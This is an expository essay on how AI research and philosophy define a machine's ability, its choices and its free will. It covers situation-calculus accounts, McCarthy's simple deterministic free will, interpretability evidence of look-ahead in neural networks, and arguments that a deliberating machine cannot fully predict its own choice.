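*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) gives a definition of ability intended to cover such plans. It uses an action selection function, σ, which assigns an action to every situation. An agent can get to a goal by following σ if the actions σ prescribes lead to a situation in which the agent knows it has reached the goal, and if at every step on the way the agent knows which action σ prescribes next. The agent can achieve the goal if there is some σ such that it knows now that it can get to the goal by following σ.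 As in Moore's definition, "there is" comes before "know", so the agent must know this about a particular σ, not just know that some suitable σ exists.

In the paper's main example, an agent wants to cut down a tree. The tree will fall after some finite number of chops. The agent doesn't know how many, but it can check whether the tree is down. The function σ, which alternates checking and chopping, always gives the agent a definite next action. However many chops the tree needs, an agent that follows σ will eventually know that the tree has fallen, so it can cut down the tree.

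If the agent can't check whether the tree is down, the definition implies that it can't achieve the goal. It would still bring the tree down if it kept chopping, but it would never know that it had.

Lespérance and colleagues proved that, when all actions are possible, an agent is able to achieve a goal, as they define ability, exactly when it knows that the goal already holds or there is an action after which it knows it will be able to achieve the goal. This equivalence doesn't work as a definition, because if we count as able only those agents whose ability we can trace back from the goal in this way, we leave out the tree-cutter. Before each check, the tree-cutter has to allow for the possibility that the tree is still standing, so it never knows that one more action will leave it knowing that the tree is down, and there is no final step to trace back from.

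Counting steps fails for the same reason. The agent knows that some number of chops will be enough, but there is no specific number that it knows will be enough. If it knew that no tree in the forest needed more than fifty chops, counting would work.

Loops that never end cause the opposite problem. Lespérance and colleagues point out that Moore's axioms don't rule out knowing how to carry out the instruction "repeat this action forever", which nobody can complete. Under Moore's second condition, an agent can carry out a plan if it can carry out what remains after the first step. But what remains of an endless loop is the same loop, so the reasoning is circular. The 2000 definition avoids this by requiring that, after finitely many steps, the agent know it has reached the goal.

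### How much the machine has to work out

Moore assumed that agents draw every logically valid conclusion from what they know. He acknowledged that real people don't reason so thoroughly, and compared the assumption to ignoring friction in physics. The assumption matters a great deal in chess, where both players can see the whole position and know all the rules. If a position contains a forced win, the winning moves follow logically from what a beginner knows. The beginner therefore knows how to win under Moore's definition, just as he can win under the definition that cuts output lines.

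Lespérance and colleagues took some of this into account by distinguishing two ways to carry out a program that leaves choices open. Suppose an agent knows that there is treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. One door has a window, and the agent's instructions are to look through it, pick a door and go through that door to reach the treasure. A "smart" agent looks ahead before choosing and uses what it saw to pick the right door. A "dumb" agent chooses arbitrarily, so it knows how to carry out a program only if every way of choosing succeeds. It needs instructions that specify which door to take depending on what it sees. Someone who delegates a task to another machine has to know which kind of agent will carry it out.

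A smart agent can use the same program for every achievable goal. The program repeatedly chooses an action and does it until the agent knows that the goal holds. Lespérance and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve a goal exactly when it has the smart kind of knowing how for this program. They admitted that this makes the planning problem "absolutely trivial" for smart agents. All the difficulty is in choosing the actions, and the definition does not limit how long that may take.

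McCarthy and Hayes had already listed three senses of "can" for a computer program that introduce this difficulty gradually. In the weakest sense, a program can achieve a result if some sub-program would achieve it and would fit in memory, whether or not the program knows of it. In the second sense, the information in memory must also imply that the sub-program would work, by a proof the program can check. In the strictest sense, the program's own problem-solving procedure would find the sub-program if given the goal. A robot that doesn't know the safe's combination can open it only in the weakest sense. A chess program may be able to force a win in the second sense but never find out how. The strictest sense is the most useful for a planner, but it is hard to apply, since a program may have no quicker way to learn whether its search would succeed than to run the search.

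### When the machine is wrong about what it knows

Suppose somebody changed the combination last night, and the robot still believes the old one is correct. Moore required that whatever an agent knows must be true, so this robot doesn't know the combination and doesn't know how to open the safe by dialling it. But it thinks it knows both, so it has no reason to look at the paper in the drawer.

Moore's two versions of the theory treat this robot differently. The axioms of his *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977), as given in course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003), imply that an agent always knows when it doesn't know something. Moore rejected this principle in 1985 because someone with a false belief lacks knowledge but is unlikely to be aware of it. The later version fits the robot better, and it implies that a machine can't always tell by introspection what it doesn't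 know how to do.

Lespérance and colleagues kept the principle. They required that an agent always knows whether it knows something, but not that what it knows is true. So the robot with the old combination counts as able to open the safe. Requiring truth as well would correct this, but together with their other conditions it would also rule out confident mistakes, which real robots make. A later doctoral thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, instead defines knowing how in terms of belief, so that an agent can change its mind about what it knows how to do, as a robot needs to when it dials the old combination and finds the safe still locked.

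### Finding out by trying

Moore also wanted a theory of how actions produce knowledge, and his example was a litmus test. A chemist dips blue litmus paper into a solution, sees its colour, and infers whether the solution is acidic. To infer this, she has to know what colour the paper is now, that she has just performed the test, and how the colour depends on the acidity. If she walks into the room and sees red paper without knowing its history, she learns nothing about the solution. Moore derived the result of the test from general principles about knowledge, so a planner could use the same principles to find which actions would serve as tests.

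A machine can learn whether it has an ability by trying to use it. In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute demonstrated this with three small humanoid robots. They silenced two and told all three that two could no longer speak, but not which ones. When asked whether they had been silenced, one robot answered aloud that it didn't know. It then heard its own voice and corrected itself, since a silenced robot could not have answered.

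The inference follows Moore's pattern. The robot knew that it had tried to speak, heard the result, and knew that only a robot that had not been silenced would make a sound. Before it tried, it could speak aloud but didn't know that the attempt would work, so by Moore's definition it didn't know how to speak aloud. It was able to find out, however, because trying to speak and listening for a sound would show whether it had been silenced.

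The demonstration is weak evidence of self-consciousness, although it attracted attention as a test of it. The robot had to recognise the voice as its own, since a silenced robot that had also tried to answer would hear the same words from its neighbour. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord illustrate this kind of recognition in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, and has no reason to look in his own trolley until he realises that he is that shopper. A robot can recognise its own voice by comparing the sound at its microphone with the command it has just sent to its loudspeaker. Its programmers can supply the rule that connects the two, so the result doesn't depend on whether the robot has any experience of hearing itself.

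Trying is also a bad way to learn about an ability when a failed attempt does damage. Bello and colleagues simulated a robot with a virus. Whenever the robot intends to help an injured comrade, the virus takes over its actions and makes it attack him instead. In the first version, the robot cannot stop itself and attacks. A rule for inferring intentions from behaviour then leads to the absurd conclusion that the robot meant both to help and to harm him. In another version, the robot monitors whether its own intentions are producing its actions and can control those actions, which stops the hijacking. The check helps the comrade only if it works before the attack is complete.

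## Choosing by comparing consequences

A machine that has worked out what it can do still has to pick an action and perform it. Early AI researchers hoped to make this step part of logic. McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program proves that it should perform a certain action, then performs it. Philosophers call this practical reasoning because it leads to action, not only to belief.

McCarthy later found a similar design in philosophy. Donald Davidson had argued in the 1960s that a person's reason for acting causes the action. By a reason, he meant a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. In his 1984 letter *Free will and determinism*, McCarthy wrote that it "might just be possible" to program a Davidsonian robot. One part of the robot would reason, and an "action scanner" would search its conclusions for any of the form "I should do X", where X is a basic action.

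The scanner must be a mechanism, not another premise. Suppose the delivery robot has concluded "I should take the bridge", and its designer adds the sentence "I should do whatever I conclude I should do". The robot can now derive "I should take the bridge" again, but it still hasn't moved. Lewis Carroll told a similar story about ordinary logic, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking Achilles for another premise before he will accept its conclusion. McCarthy thought Achilles should have answered that he uses the rule of inference because that is how he is built. A robot could give the same answer about why it moves when it concludes that it should.

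People can decide that they should do something and then fail to try, but a Davidsonian robot can't while its scanner works. People also have wishes they would rather not have, such as a smoker's wish for a cigarette. McCarthy saw little reason to build this into a robot, which should be able to change its wishes to suit its higher goals.

This design doesn't specify how to derive "I should do X". In the Missouri program, a human experimenter supplies the proof. A robot that works alone needs rules for inferring what to do from facts about its options.

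### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy proposed a minimal set of such rules in 2000. In the situation calculus, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent does action a in situation s. Writing x ≺ y for "x is not so good as y", the rules are:

Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s)

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ ∀s′ (Can(s′, s) → s′ ≺ Result(a, s)) → Should(a, s)

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) ≺ Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s)

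By the first rule, the agent can reach any situation that a possible action would produce. The second is meant as an instruction to take the action with the best result, and the third implies that the agent won't take an action if it can get a better result from another.

Both routes are possible for the delivery robot, so it can conclude that it can reach the depot through the tunnel. The tunnel has the worse result according to its time estimates, so by the third rule the robot won't take it. The robot has now proved both "I can" and "I won't" from the same facts, and neither proof mentions its code.

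The second rule never applies as written, because it requires every reachable situation to be worse than Result(a, s), which is itself reachable and cannot be worse than itself. McCarthy writes "every other situation" in his English explanation, and the rule works once we add that s′ must differ from Result(a, s). Even then, it does not apply when two routes tie for best.

The third rule, "I won't do anything worse than the best I can do," is a claim about how the robot decides, while the first, "I can take the tunnel," depends on the robot's surroundings and motors. The third rule would be false of a robot with a faulty planner, and a designer can make it true by building the robot to decide that way.

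### Simple deterministic free will

Between 2002 and 2005 McCarthy developed these rules into a theory he called simple deterministic free will. It splits conditional choice into two stages, one that lists the available actions with their results and one that picks an action from the list.

The first stage uses what McCarthy called a non-deterministic theory. By this he did not mean that anything happens by chance. The theory gives the result of each action but does not specify which action occurs, so it describes a future with branches. The second stage removes the branches. For an actor with two available actions, a1 and a2, McCarthy used two formulas, which come to this after a small tidying of the notation:

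Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and a2 otherwise

The actor does whatever Choose picks. Choose picks a1 if the actor prefers a1's result to a2's, and a2 if the actor has no preference between them. A tie therefore doesn't leave the machine unable to choose, as it would under the rules of 2000.

In McCarthy's example, a man called greedy John can do A1 or A2 in situation S0. A1 leads to S1, where he has $2 million, and A2 leads to S2, where he has $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer. These facts describe two possible futures but don't determine which one John gets.

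John prefers S1 to S2 because $2 million is more than $1 million. Therefore Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1, and by the first formula Does(John, A1) occurs in S0, so the next situation is S1. The description of what happens is now deterministic, but deriving it this way requires knowing what A2 would have led to.

The derivation assumes that A1 and A2 are the only actions available, which McCarthy mentioned but did not write out. Suppose there were also an action A3 that would bring John $3 million. The formulas would imply that he does A1 when applied to A1 and A2, but that he does A3 when applied to A1 and A3. A robot would have to assume that its list of actions is complete and be ready to withdraw its conclusion if it learned otherwise. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning.

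As McCarthy pointed out, the Result(a, s) that the agent computes is also much less detailed than a full state of the world. The delivery robot's "result of taking the tunnel" might contain only a location and an arrival time. McCarthy thought that part of the problem of building human-level AI was inventing the right kind of object for Result(a, s) to be.

McCarthy gave even less detail about preferences. Greedy John cares only about money, so he can immediately rank any two situations. In the 1984 letter, McCarthy had doubted that such a ranking was realistic for people, who pursue several goals in parallel and avoid weighing them against each other until they conflict. He thought robots might do well to work the same way. A household robot may never need to compare an ice cream soda for its owner with the risk of triggering someone's cat allergy.

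### Knowing about one's choices

Greedy John has a choice, but nothing in the formulas implies that he knows he has one. McCarthy treated this knowledge as a separate and higher ability. A typical chess program of his time listed the legal moves, scored each one, and played the move with the highest score. It never examined the list as a whole, as human players do when they call a position cramped because it offers few moves that aren't disastrous. Human players also try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy guessed that a program would need a richer structure of choices to match Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, with a millionth of the computation.

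A robot that knows about its choices can also try to get more of them. It might notice that it often has too few possibilities in a certain kind of situation and arrange to have more next time. To express this, McCarthy defined an ordering of situations by freedom. Situation s1 is at least as free as s2 for a person if

∀f (∃a Holds(f, Result(Does(person, a), s2)) → ∃a Holds(f, Result(Does(person, a), s1)))

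Here f stands for any fluent, a condition that can be true in some situations and false in others. The formula means that the person could bring about with one action from s1 anything he could bring about with one action from s2.

One of McCarthy's examples is a man who drives to work instead of cycling so that he can shop on the way home if he wants to. The definition does not quite imply that driving leaves him freer, because he gives up the chance to be at home this evening having cycled both ways. If that condition counts as a fluent, neither situation is at least as free as the other. Almost any two situations will differ in some such way, so the ordering is useful only if f ranges over conditions that the person cares about. The definition also needs to allow for more than one action, since shopping takes several.

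More freedom is not always better. McCarthy mentioned people who limit their own options by burning their bridges, nailing a flag to the mast or promising to love until death. He suggested that they may fear their preferences will change, or may benefit now from the commitment, but he found the conditions for limiting one's options too difficult to formalize.

### What would happen if

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, had a similar theory. His book *Good and Real* (2006) contrasted situation-action machinery with "prediction-value machinery", and McCarthy thought Drescher's idea of a choice system matched his own fairly well. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* illustrates this idea with a virtual world whose program fixes everything that will ever happen in it. A creature in this world would get fruit if it moved right and fall off a cliff if it moved left.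 It works this out, prefers the fruit, and moves right.

For Drescher, choosing consists of that computation. He argued that the creature is still choosing even though the outcome was already determined, just as a computer is still adding a list of numbers even though the total was already determined. Creatures that choose this way also do better than fatalists, who see no point in doing anything in particular, so engineers have reason to build them and natural selection favors them.

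Drescher then asked what "would" means in "it would fall off the cliff". McCarthy and Hayes had answered by imagining that the machine's output lines are cut and different signals are sent from that moment on, which leaves the past as it was. Drescher wanted a broader relation. He assumed a deterministic universe and called a past state a P-state if the laws of physics imply that his hand is up exactly a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the state a billion years ago was a P-state, and if he lowers it, it wasn't. Neither action changes or causes the past, but he argued that he has as much choice about whether that state was a P-state as he has about his hand.

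The difference affects decisions in Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or take it together with $1,000 in plain view. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it predicted that the person would take only the box, and left it empty otherwise. If we find the result of each action by cutting the person's outputs, the box's contents are the same for both actions, so taking both the box and the $1,000 always yields $1,000 more. On Drescher's reading, the contents vary with the action, and taking only the box leads to the $1 million.

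Greedy John could therefore take one box or two, depending on how his theory specifies Result. McCarthy's formulas work equally well with either theory. Drescher admitted he had no precise account of the relation he wanted. He argued for it mainly by pointing out that people who take one box leave richer. Those who take both reply that the situation rewards people for being irrational.

### "Could" as a label in a search

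In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, used search programs to examine the same word. He described a simple planner that starts from the present state and keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco, and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the planner has a plan for reaching it.

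Yudkowsky proposed that "I could get there" is what this label feels like to a person whose brain runs such a search. The planner must treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to build paths from. So a man can truthfully say he could step off a cliff, meaning that he would fall if he chose to step, even though, given his brain, he will never choose to. Yudkowsky held that people go wrong when they mistake the label for a property of the world. They then hear "the world is deterministic" as "every action except one is impossible", which seems to contradict what they feel.

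A planner can also rule out states without trying them. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody has to cover one of three boards with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring cells. The cells can be coloured so that every domino covers one grey and one yellow cell. Two of the boards have unequal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so dominoes cannot cover them, and the search can skip both.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, signing as Scott Aaronson, objected that a person's search may never generate many of the things he could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a ridiculous costume. If "could" means that a search has found a path, the person can't do this until he thinks of it, which seems wrong. Aaronson suggested talking about the space of states that a person could represent instead of the algorithm that searches it.

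A planner can also label a place as reachable when it isn't, for example because its map shows a road that has since collapsed. The label seems best understood as the planner's belief about what it can do, and McCarthy and Hayes's definition is one account of what would make that belief true. This reading is compatible with Yudkowsky's description of "could" as having found actions which, if taken, *would* lead to the state, since whether they would is a fact about the world outside the planner.

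### The same moves from a table

For small problems, a decision algorithm can work by directly outputting the only action it can output, although Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody can make one work this way. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play, and McCarthy observed that a programmer could store the right move for each in a table. The usual program considers its possible moves and the replies to them. The program with the table would make the same moves by looking them up, and McCarthy denied that it had simple deterministic free will. He drew the same distinction for chess endings, for which Ken Thompson had built programs that played positions with five or fewer pieces from tables, without looking ahead.

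Yudkowsky's point still holds in a weaker form, because something has to fill in the table. Thompson's computer did so by working backwards from finished positions, comparing the moves before any game began.

By McCarthy's criterion, whether a machine chooses depends on its internal structure, so two machines can make all the same moves even though only one of them chooses. The difference matters when the game changes. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, a programmer can adapt the searching program by changing its test for a win, but may have to recompute every entry in the table. Similarly, if the estimated time for the tunnel drops to ten minutes, a delivery robot that compares routes will switch to the tunnel, but one with the rule "take the bridge on weekdays" will not.

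Some programs fall between a search and a table of moves. A program might search the first time a position comes up, save the answer, and look it up after that. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular decision by this program was a choice than whether the program has free will. Another program might store a score for every move in every position and play the move with the highest score. It compares moves without working out where they lead. It doesn't fit McCarthy's formulas, which require results, but it fits a generalization he considered, in which the actor prefers one action to another directly. McCarthy doubted this generalization because he couldn't see how to represent everyday preferences between actions except through their results. Another reason to doubt it is that it would count the program with stored scores as choosing.

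Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI at the University of Birmingham, thought no single line divides systems that have free will from those that don't. In *How to Dispose of the Free-Will Issue* (1992), he replaced the question of whether a system has free will with a series of questions about its design. One is whether an agent can hold several motives and compare them. Another is whether its motives all derive from one top-level goal, such as winning a game, or come from independent sources. A third is whether it can revise its motives after experience. An agent may have any mixture of these features, and Sloman thought that once we know which it has, there is no further fact about its freedom to discover.

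Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, applied the idea to mental concepts in general. He argued that they are cluster concepts, which cover many loosely related features, and that we assume a certain kind of information-processing design when we use them. McCarthy agreed that free will comes in degrees and kinds, and gave none to a car, a little to a chess program and a lot to a person. But he picked out one feature, the comparison of consequences, as basic. That choice suits an engineer, because planning requires comparing consequences. Sloman could accept everything McCarthy wrote about comparison and still count it as one design difference among many.

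### Blinking, apes and frogs

McCarthy and Dennett disagreed about which feature of free will to pick. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued that some events are avoidable, or "evitable", even in a deterministic world, and that evolution makes more of them so. McCarthy took the example of a species with eyes but no blink reflex. Once the species evolves the reflex, many injuries from things hitting the animals' eyes become evitable, but McCarthy saw no free will in blinking because the animal doesn't compare it with not blinking. He thought an animal would be exercising free will if it weighed the risk to its eyes before going through some bushes.

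Dennett told McCarthy by email that the blink reflex involves no significant free will in his sense either, so their dispute was narrower than the example suggests. They still disagreed about complexity, since Dennett thought free will depends on a system's complexity, while McCarthy offered greedy John as perhaps the simplest system that has it.

McCarthy doubted that animals compare consequences, although Dennett had told him of experiments that suggested apes sometimes do. He proposed a test in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off that side of a shelf. A baffle, a small plate set by the experimenter, then deflects the prize to either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, it might simply memorize which way to push for each of the two settings. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles with two settings each, which makes 64 combinations.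 The ape would train on 32 of them. If it then succeeded on the other 32 without more trial and error, he thought it reasonable to conclude that it could follow the prize's path in its mind.

Success would rule out memory of the individual combinations. It would also rule out luck, since an ape that guessed would get all 32 right about once in four billion attempts. But the ape could still have used a shortcut. If the last baffle alone decided where the prize went, the ape could ignore the other five, so the experimenter would need a layout without such rules. The ape could also trace the path backwards from its seat to the lever and find the push that works without considering what the other push would do. This is planning, but McCarthy's formulas require the results of both actions.

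McCarthy imagined a test of whether frogs choose, based on activity in the frog's brain. Suppose one area of the brain responds to the taste of a fly and becomes weakly active when the frog only sees one. If a frog that saw two flies activated this area for each in turn, and then consistently caught the one whose taste it favoured, McCarthy would give up his view that frogs don't choose.

### Looking for look-ahead inside networks

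Researchers can now run experiments of this kind on artificial neural networks, where they can record and change every internal signal. McCarthy noted that all programs for the full game of chess looked ahead, and he conjectured that successful ones must have at least simple deterministic free will. Chess networks are a good test of this conjecture because some now play strong chess without any search program around them, taking in a position and giving a move after one fixed pass of calculation. Such a network is either a vast set of situation-action rules, which would make it a counterexample, or it has learned to look ahead internally.

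Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network with search turned off. They took puzzles with a clear best line of play and slightly altered a copy of each position so that the copy had a different best move. Then they ran the network on the original position while replacing its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered copy. This made little difference for most squares, but it often spoiled the network's choice of move when the square was where the player would move after the opponent's reply. The network's present move therefore depended on information about a later one. They also trained a small separate model to predict that later move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

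This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions, but it concerns the line the network was going to play. A player could follow one promising line to its end without examining any other. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the same network and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though the look-ahead varied a great deal between positions. The paper also found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves, which is closer to what McCarthy required.

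Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent was model-free: it learned from rewards, and its designers gave it no simulator for predicting what its actions would do. The researchers could read its intended route from its internal activity, square by square, before it moved. In levels with a short route and a long one, they then added the signals for the long route to that activity, and the agent often took it. So the internal route was a plan that guided the agent. The plans also improved when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move.

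Training produced something in the Sokoban agent that works much like a search, although the training method includes no step that compares consequences and the term "model-free" suggests a table of scores like the one described above. A machine's design documents can therefore mislead readers about how it chooses.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) presents evidence that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse, even though it produces text a word or part of a word at a time. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They found internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the signal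 for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a signal for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The model therefore had a target word in advance and wrote the line to reach it. It also had two candidate words available at once, much as the delivery robot has two routes. The experiment doesn't show that the model predicted the line each word would lead to and chose between the words by comparing those lines. The sound of "grab it" may have activated both words, and the model may have used the one with the stronger activation. In that case, the choice would be closer to a situation-action rule, even though the model planned the rest of the line around the chosen word.

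To show that a network compares consequences, researchers would need to change what it represents about the option it rejects. If they could raise the network's estimate of that option's result, change nothing else, and see the network switch to that option, this would be like telling the delivery robot that the tunnel now takes ten minutes.

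## Why a machine that is deciding treats its choice as open

While the delivery robot compares its two routes, it keeps both on the list of things it can do. McCarthy and Hayes argued that a machine that decides by reasoning "does not know (has not computed) in advance what it will do", so it is appropriate for the machine to consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

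This reason combines the claim that the robot can take either route with the claim that it doesn't yet know which one it will take. The ability doesn't depend on the ignorance, since the robot can still take the tunnel after the planner has settled on the bridge. The robot needs the list of routes because it doesn't know which one it will take. Once it knows, it has no reason to go on comparing them.

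Ignorance is also different from indeterminism. At eight in the morning, the robot doesn't yet know which route it will take, even though its program and the traffic data already determine the route. In *Determinism and Mind*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny made the corresponding point about people. He told his audience that he had not thrown a piece of chalk into the third row thirty seconds earlier, but that he could have. He thought it could be true that he was able to do something even if it was predictable that he wouldn't.

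The robot may have some idea of what it will choose. If it has taken the bridge on 285 of the last 300 mornings, it can predict before it looks at the traffic that it will probably take the bridge again. But several writers have argued that a deciding machine can never fully know its choice in advance. Their arguments share a core idea that is easiest to see in a very simple machine.

### A machine that does the opposite

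Suppose somebody tells the robot each morning which route it will take, either "bridge" or "tunnel", and the robot's program makes it take the other one. Neither forecast can be correct, no matter how much the forecaster knows or how fast they can compute.

A deterministic robot can respond to the two announcements in four ways:

| The robot's rule | Route after hearing "bridge" | Route after hearing "tunnel" | Correct announcements |
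|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | Bridge | Bridge | "Bridge" |
| Always take the tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel | "Tunnel" |
| Do what the forecast says | Bridge | Tunnel | Both |
| Do the opposite | Tunnel | Bridge | Neither |

The contrary robot defeats only the forecasts it hears. A forecaster who knows the robot's rule can announce "bridge" but write "tunnel" on a hidden piece of paper. The hidden forecast will be right every morning because the robot is deterministic.

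A forecast is harder to hide from the robot if the robot makes it. A robot that checks its own forecast before acting and then does the opposite can never forecast correctly. But that result depends on the rule of doing the opposite, which a delivery robot has no reason to follow. A robot that takes the faster route could receive a correct forecast and still choose by its time estimates.

A forecaster can sometimes announce a correct forecast even to a contrary robot. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p that the robot will take the bridge, and the robot uses a random device to take the bridge with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 50% is then correct. This doesn't work if the contrary robot is deterministic, because its route is certain once the forecast is announced.

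### How believing a forecast changes the believer

Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain and communication, argued in 1960 that a person's choice has a "logical indeterminacy" even if his brain is a machine. Suppose a scientist works out a complete description of the state that a man's brain will be in when he chooses. If the man comes to believe this description, the belief changes his brain, so the description may no longer fit, even if he has no wish to defy it. The scientist can allow for this change and work out a description that would be correct if the man believed it, but it would be wrong if he did not. So there is no complete description that the man would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

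MacKay's argument works because a complete description of a man's brain includes his beliefs. A forecast of his action leaves out nearly all of that description, so it can be correct whether or not he believes it. For example, if the tunnel takes an hour longer, the delivery robot will take the bridge whatever it believes about its choice. The argument therefore shows that a person can't simply accept an outsider's complete account of his brain as binding on him. It doesn't show that his choice of route is indeterminate, even from his own point of view.

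Karl Popper suggested in 1950 that paradoxes like those Kurt Gödel found in mathematical logic can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour. In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) presented his argument as a way to make the suggestions of Popper and MacKay mathematically precise.

### Lloyd's two proofs

Lloyd assumed that anything that makes decisions obeys the laws of physics and that a computer can in principle simulate those laws. Each decider then corresponds to a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or runs forever.

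No program can determine, for every decider and every problem, what the decider will do, including whether it will ever reach a decision. Such a program would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every case. This holds for deterministic deciders and for those with a random element.

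The proof doesn't apply to the delivery robot, whose planner always produces an answer. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so a large enough second computer could work out whether the first will stop.

Lloyd knew that unlimited resources made the result less relevant to real decisions, so he added a proof for deciders with a deadline. If a decider has not answered after T steps, where T depends on the length of its input, its answer counts as no. A master program for these deciders is easy to write, since it can run the decider and wait, but Lloyd argued that no master program can always finish within the same limit T.

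To see why, suppose some program f could forecast every decider's answer within the deadline. We give every decider a number and build a new decider g, which is the contrary robot with f built into it. When g receives the number k, it uses f to forecast what decider k would answer if given its own number, then gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also meets the deadline and has a number of its own. When we give g its own number, f forecasts g's answer and g gives the opposite. The forecast is therefore wrong, so no such f can exist.

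Lloyd concluded that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and wrote that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to put in at least as much effort as the decider. That claim goes beyond the proof, which shows that a method that works for every decider must sometimes be slower than the decider it is forecasting. The proof allows quick forecasts of particular deciders. For example, suppose a program adds the whole numbers from one to a billion, one at a time, and answers yes if the total is even. Someone who knows the formula for such sums can find the answer with one multiplication.

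Lloyd's own anecdote is another counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew what he would order. She predicted it without simulating his brain, and he could have made the same forecast from the same evidence.

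There is still a good engineering reason to expect that a machine will not know its choice while it is deciding. If the robot had a quick and completely reliable way to forecast what its planner would choose, its designer could remove the planner and let the robot act on the forecast. Making the forecast would then be how the robot decides, and it would not know its choice until the forecast was finished. A machine can have, alongside its planner, a forecast that takes less computation but is sometimes wrong, such as one based on the robot's record of 300 mornings.

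Lloyd also proposed a test of four questions for a person or machine to ask itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour, at least partially? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? Lloyd thought anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thought a smartphone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to apps.

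The last question is too crude, since Lloyd could have predicted what he would have for lunch. The test also concerns only what a machine would believe about itself. Lloyd accepted that an incompatibilist could read his results as explaining why people have the illusion of free will.

### The standpoint of the deliberator

The arguments about prediction try to show that a deliberator lacks a certain kind of knowledge. A tradition going back to Immanuel Kant holds that deciding and predicting involve different questions, whatever the deliberator knows. Kant wrote that a rational being has to act "under the idea of freedom". When it asks what to do, it looks for reasons for and against each action, and a list of the causes acting on it would not answer the question. Kant did not infer that its behaviour is unpredictable. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*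 (2002), quotes a passage in which Kant imagines knowing a man's character and circumstances well enough to predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse. Kant thought we could still maintain that the man is free.

In 1998, Hilary Bok used this idea to define the possibilities that matter to a deliberator as the actions it would perform if it chose them. Driving through the tunnel is a possibility for the delivery robot in this sense, because the robot would do it if its planner chose it. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" gives the same result when we cut the line between the planner and the motor controller. Neither definition depends on whether the planner could have chosen differently.

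Philosophers disagree about what a deliberator must believe. Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about what he already knows he will do, and that a deliberator must believe the action is up to him. Taylor thought this belief conflicts with determinism. If he was right, the delivery robot could deliberate only by believing something false about itself. Tomis Kapitan replied that the options need to be open only relative to the deliberator's beliefs, so it is enough that the robot's beliefs don't already settle which route it will take.

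But this condition alone is too weak. Suppose the robot knows that the city has closed one of the two routes but can't find out which. Taking either route is consistent with its beliefs, yet it can't sensibly deliberate about which to take, because it doesn't know that its choice will make a difference. Derk Pereboom therefore added a condition about efficacy. The deliberator must believe of each option that it would normally carry that option out if it judged it best. On an ordinary morning, the delivery robot can meet both conditions with true beliefs while believing that it is deterministic.

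### Bets on one's own actions

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that a deliberator should not even think one of its choices more likely than another, which is a stronger requirement than not already knowing what it will do. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberator never gives any of its options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all.

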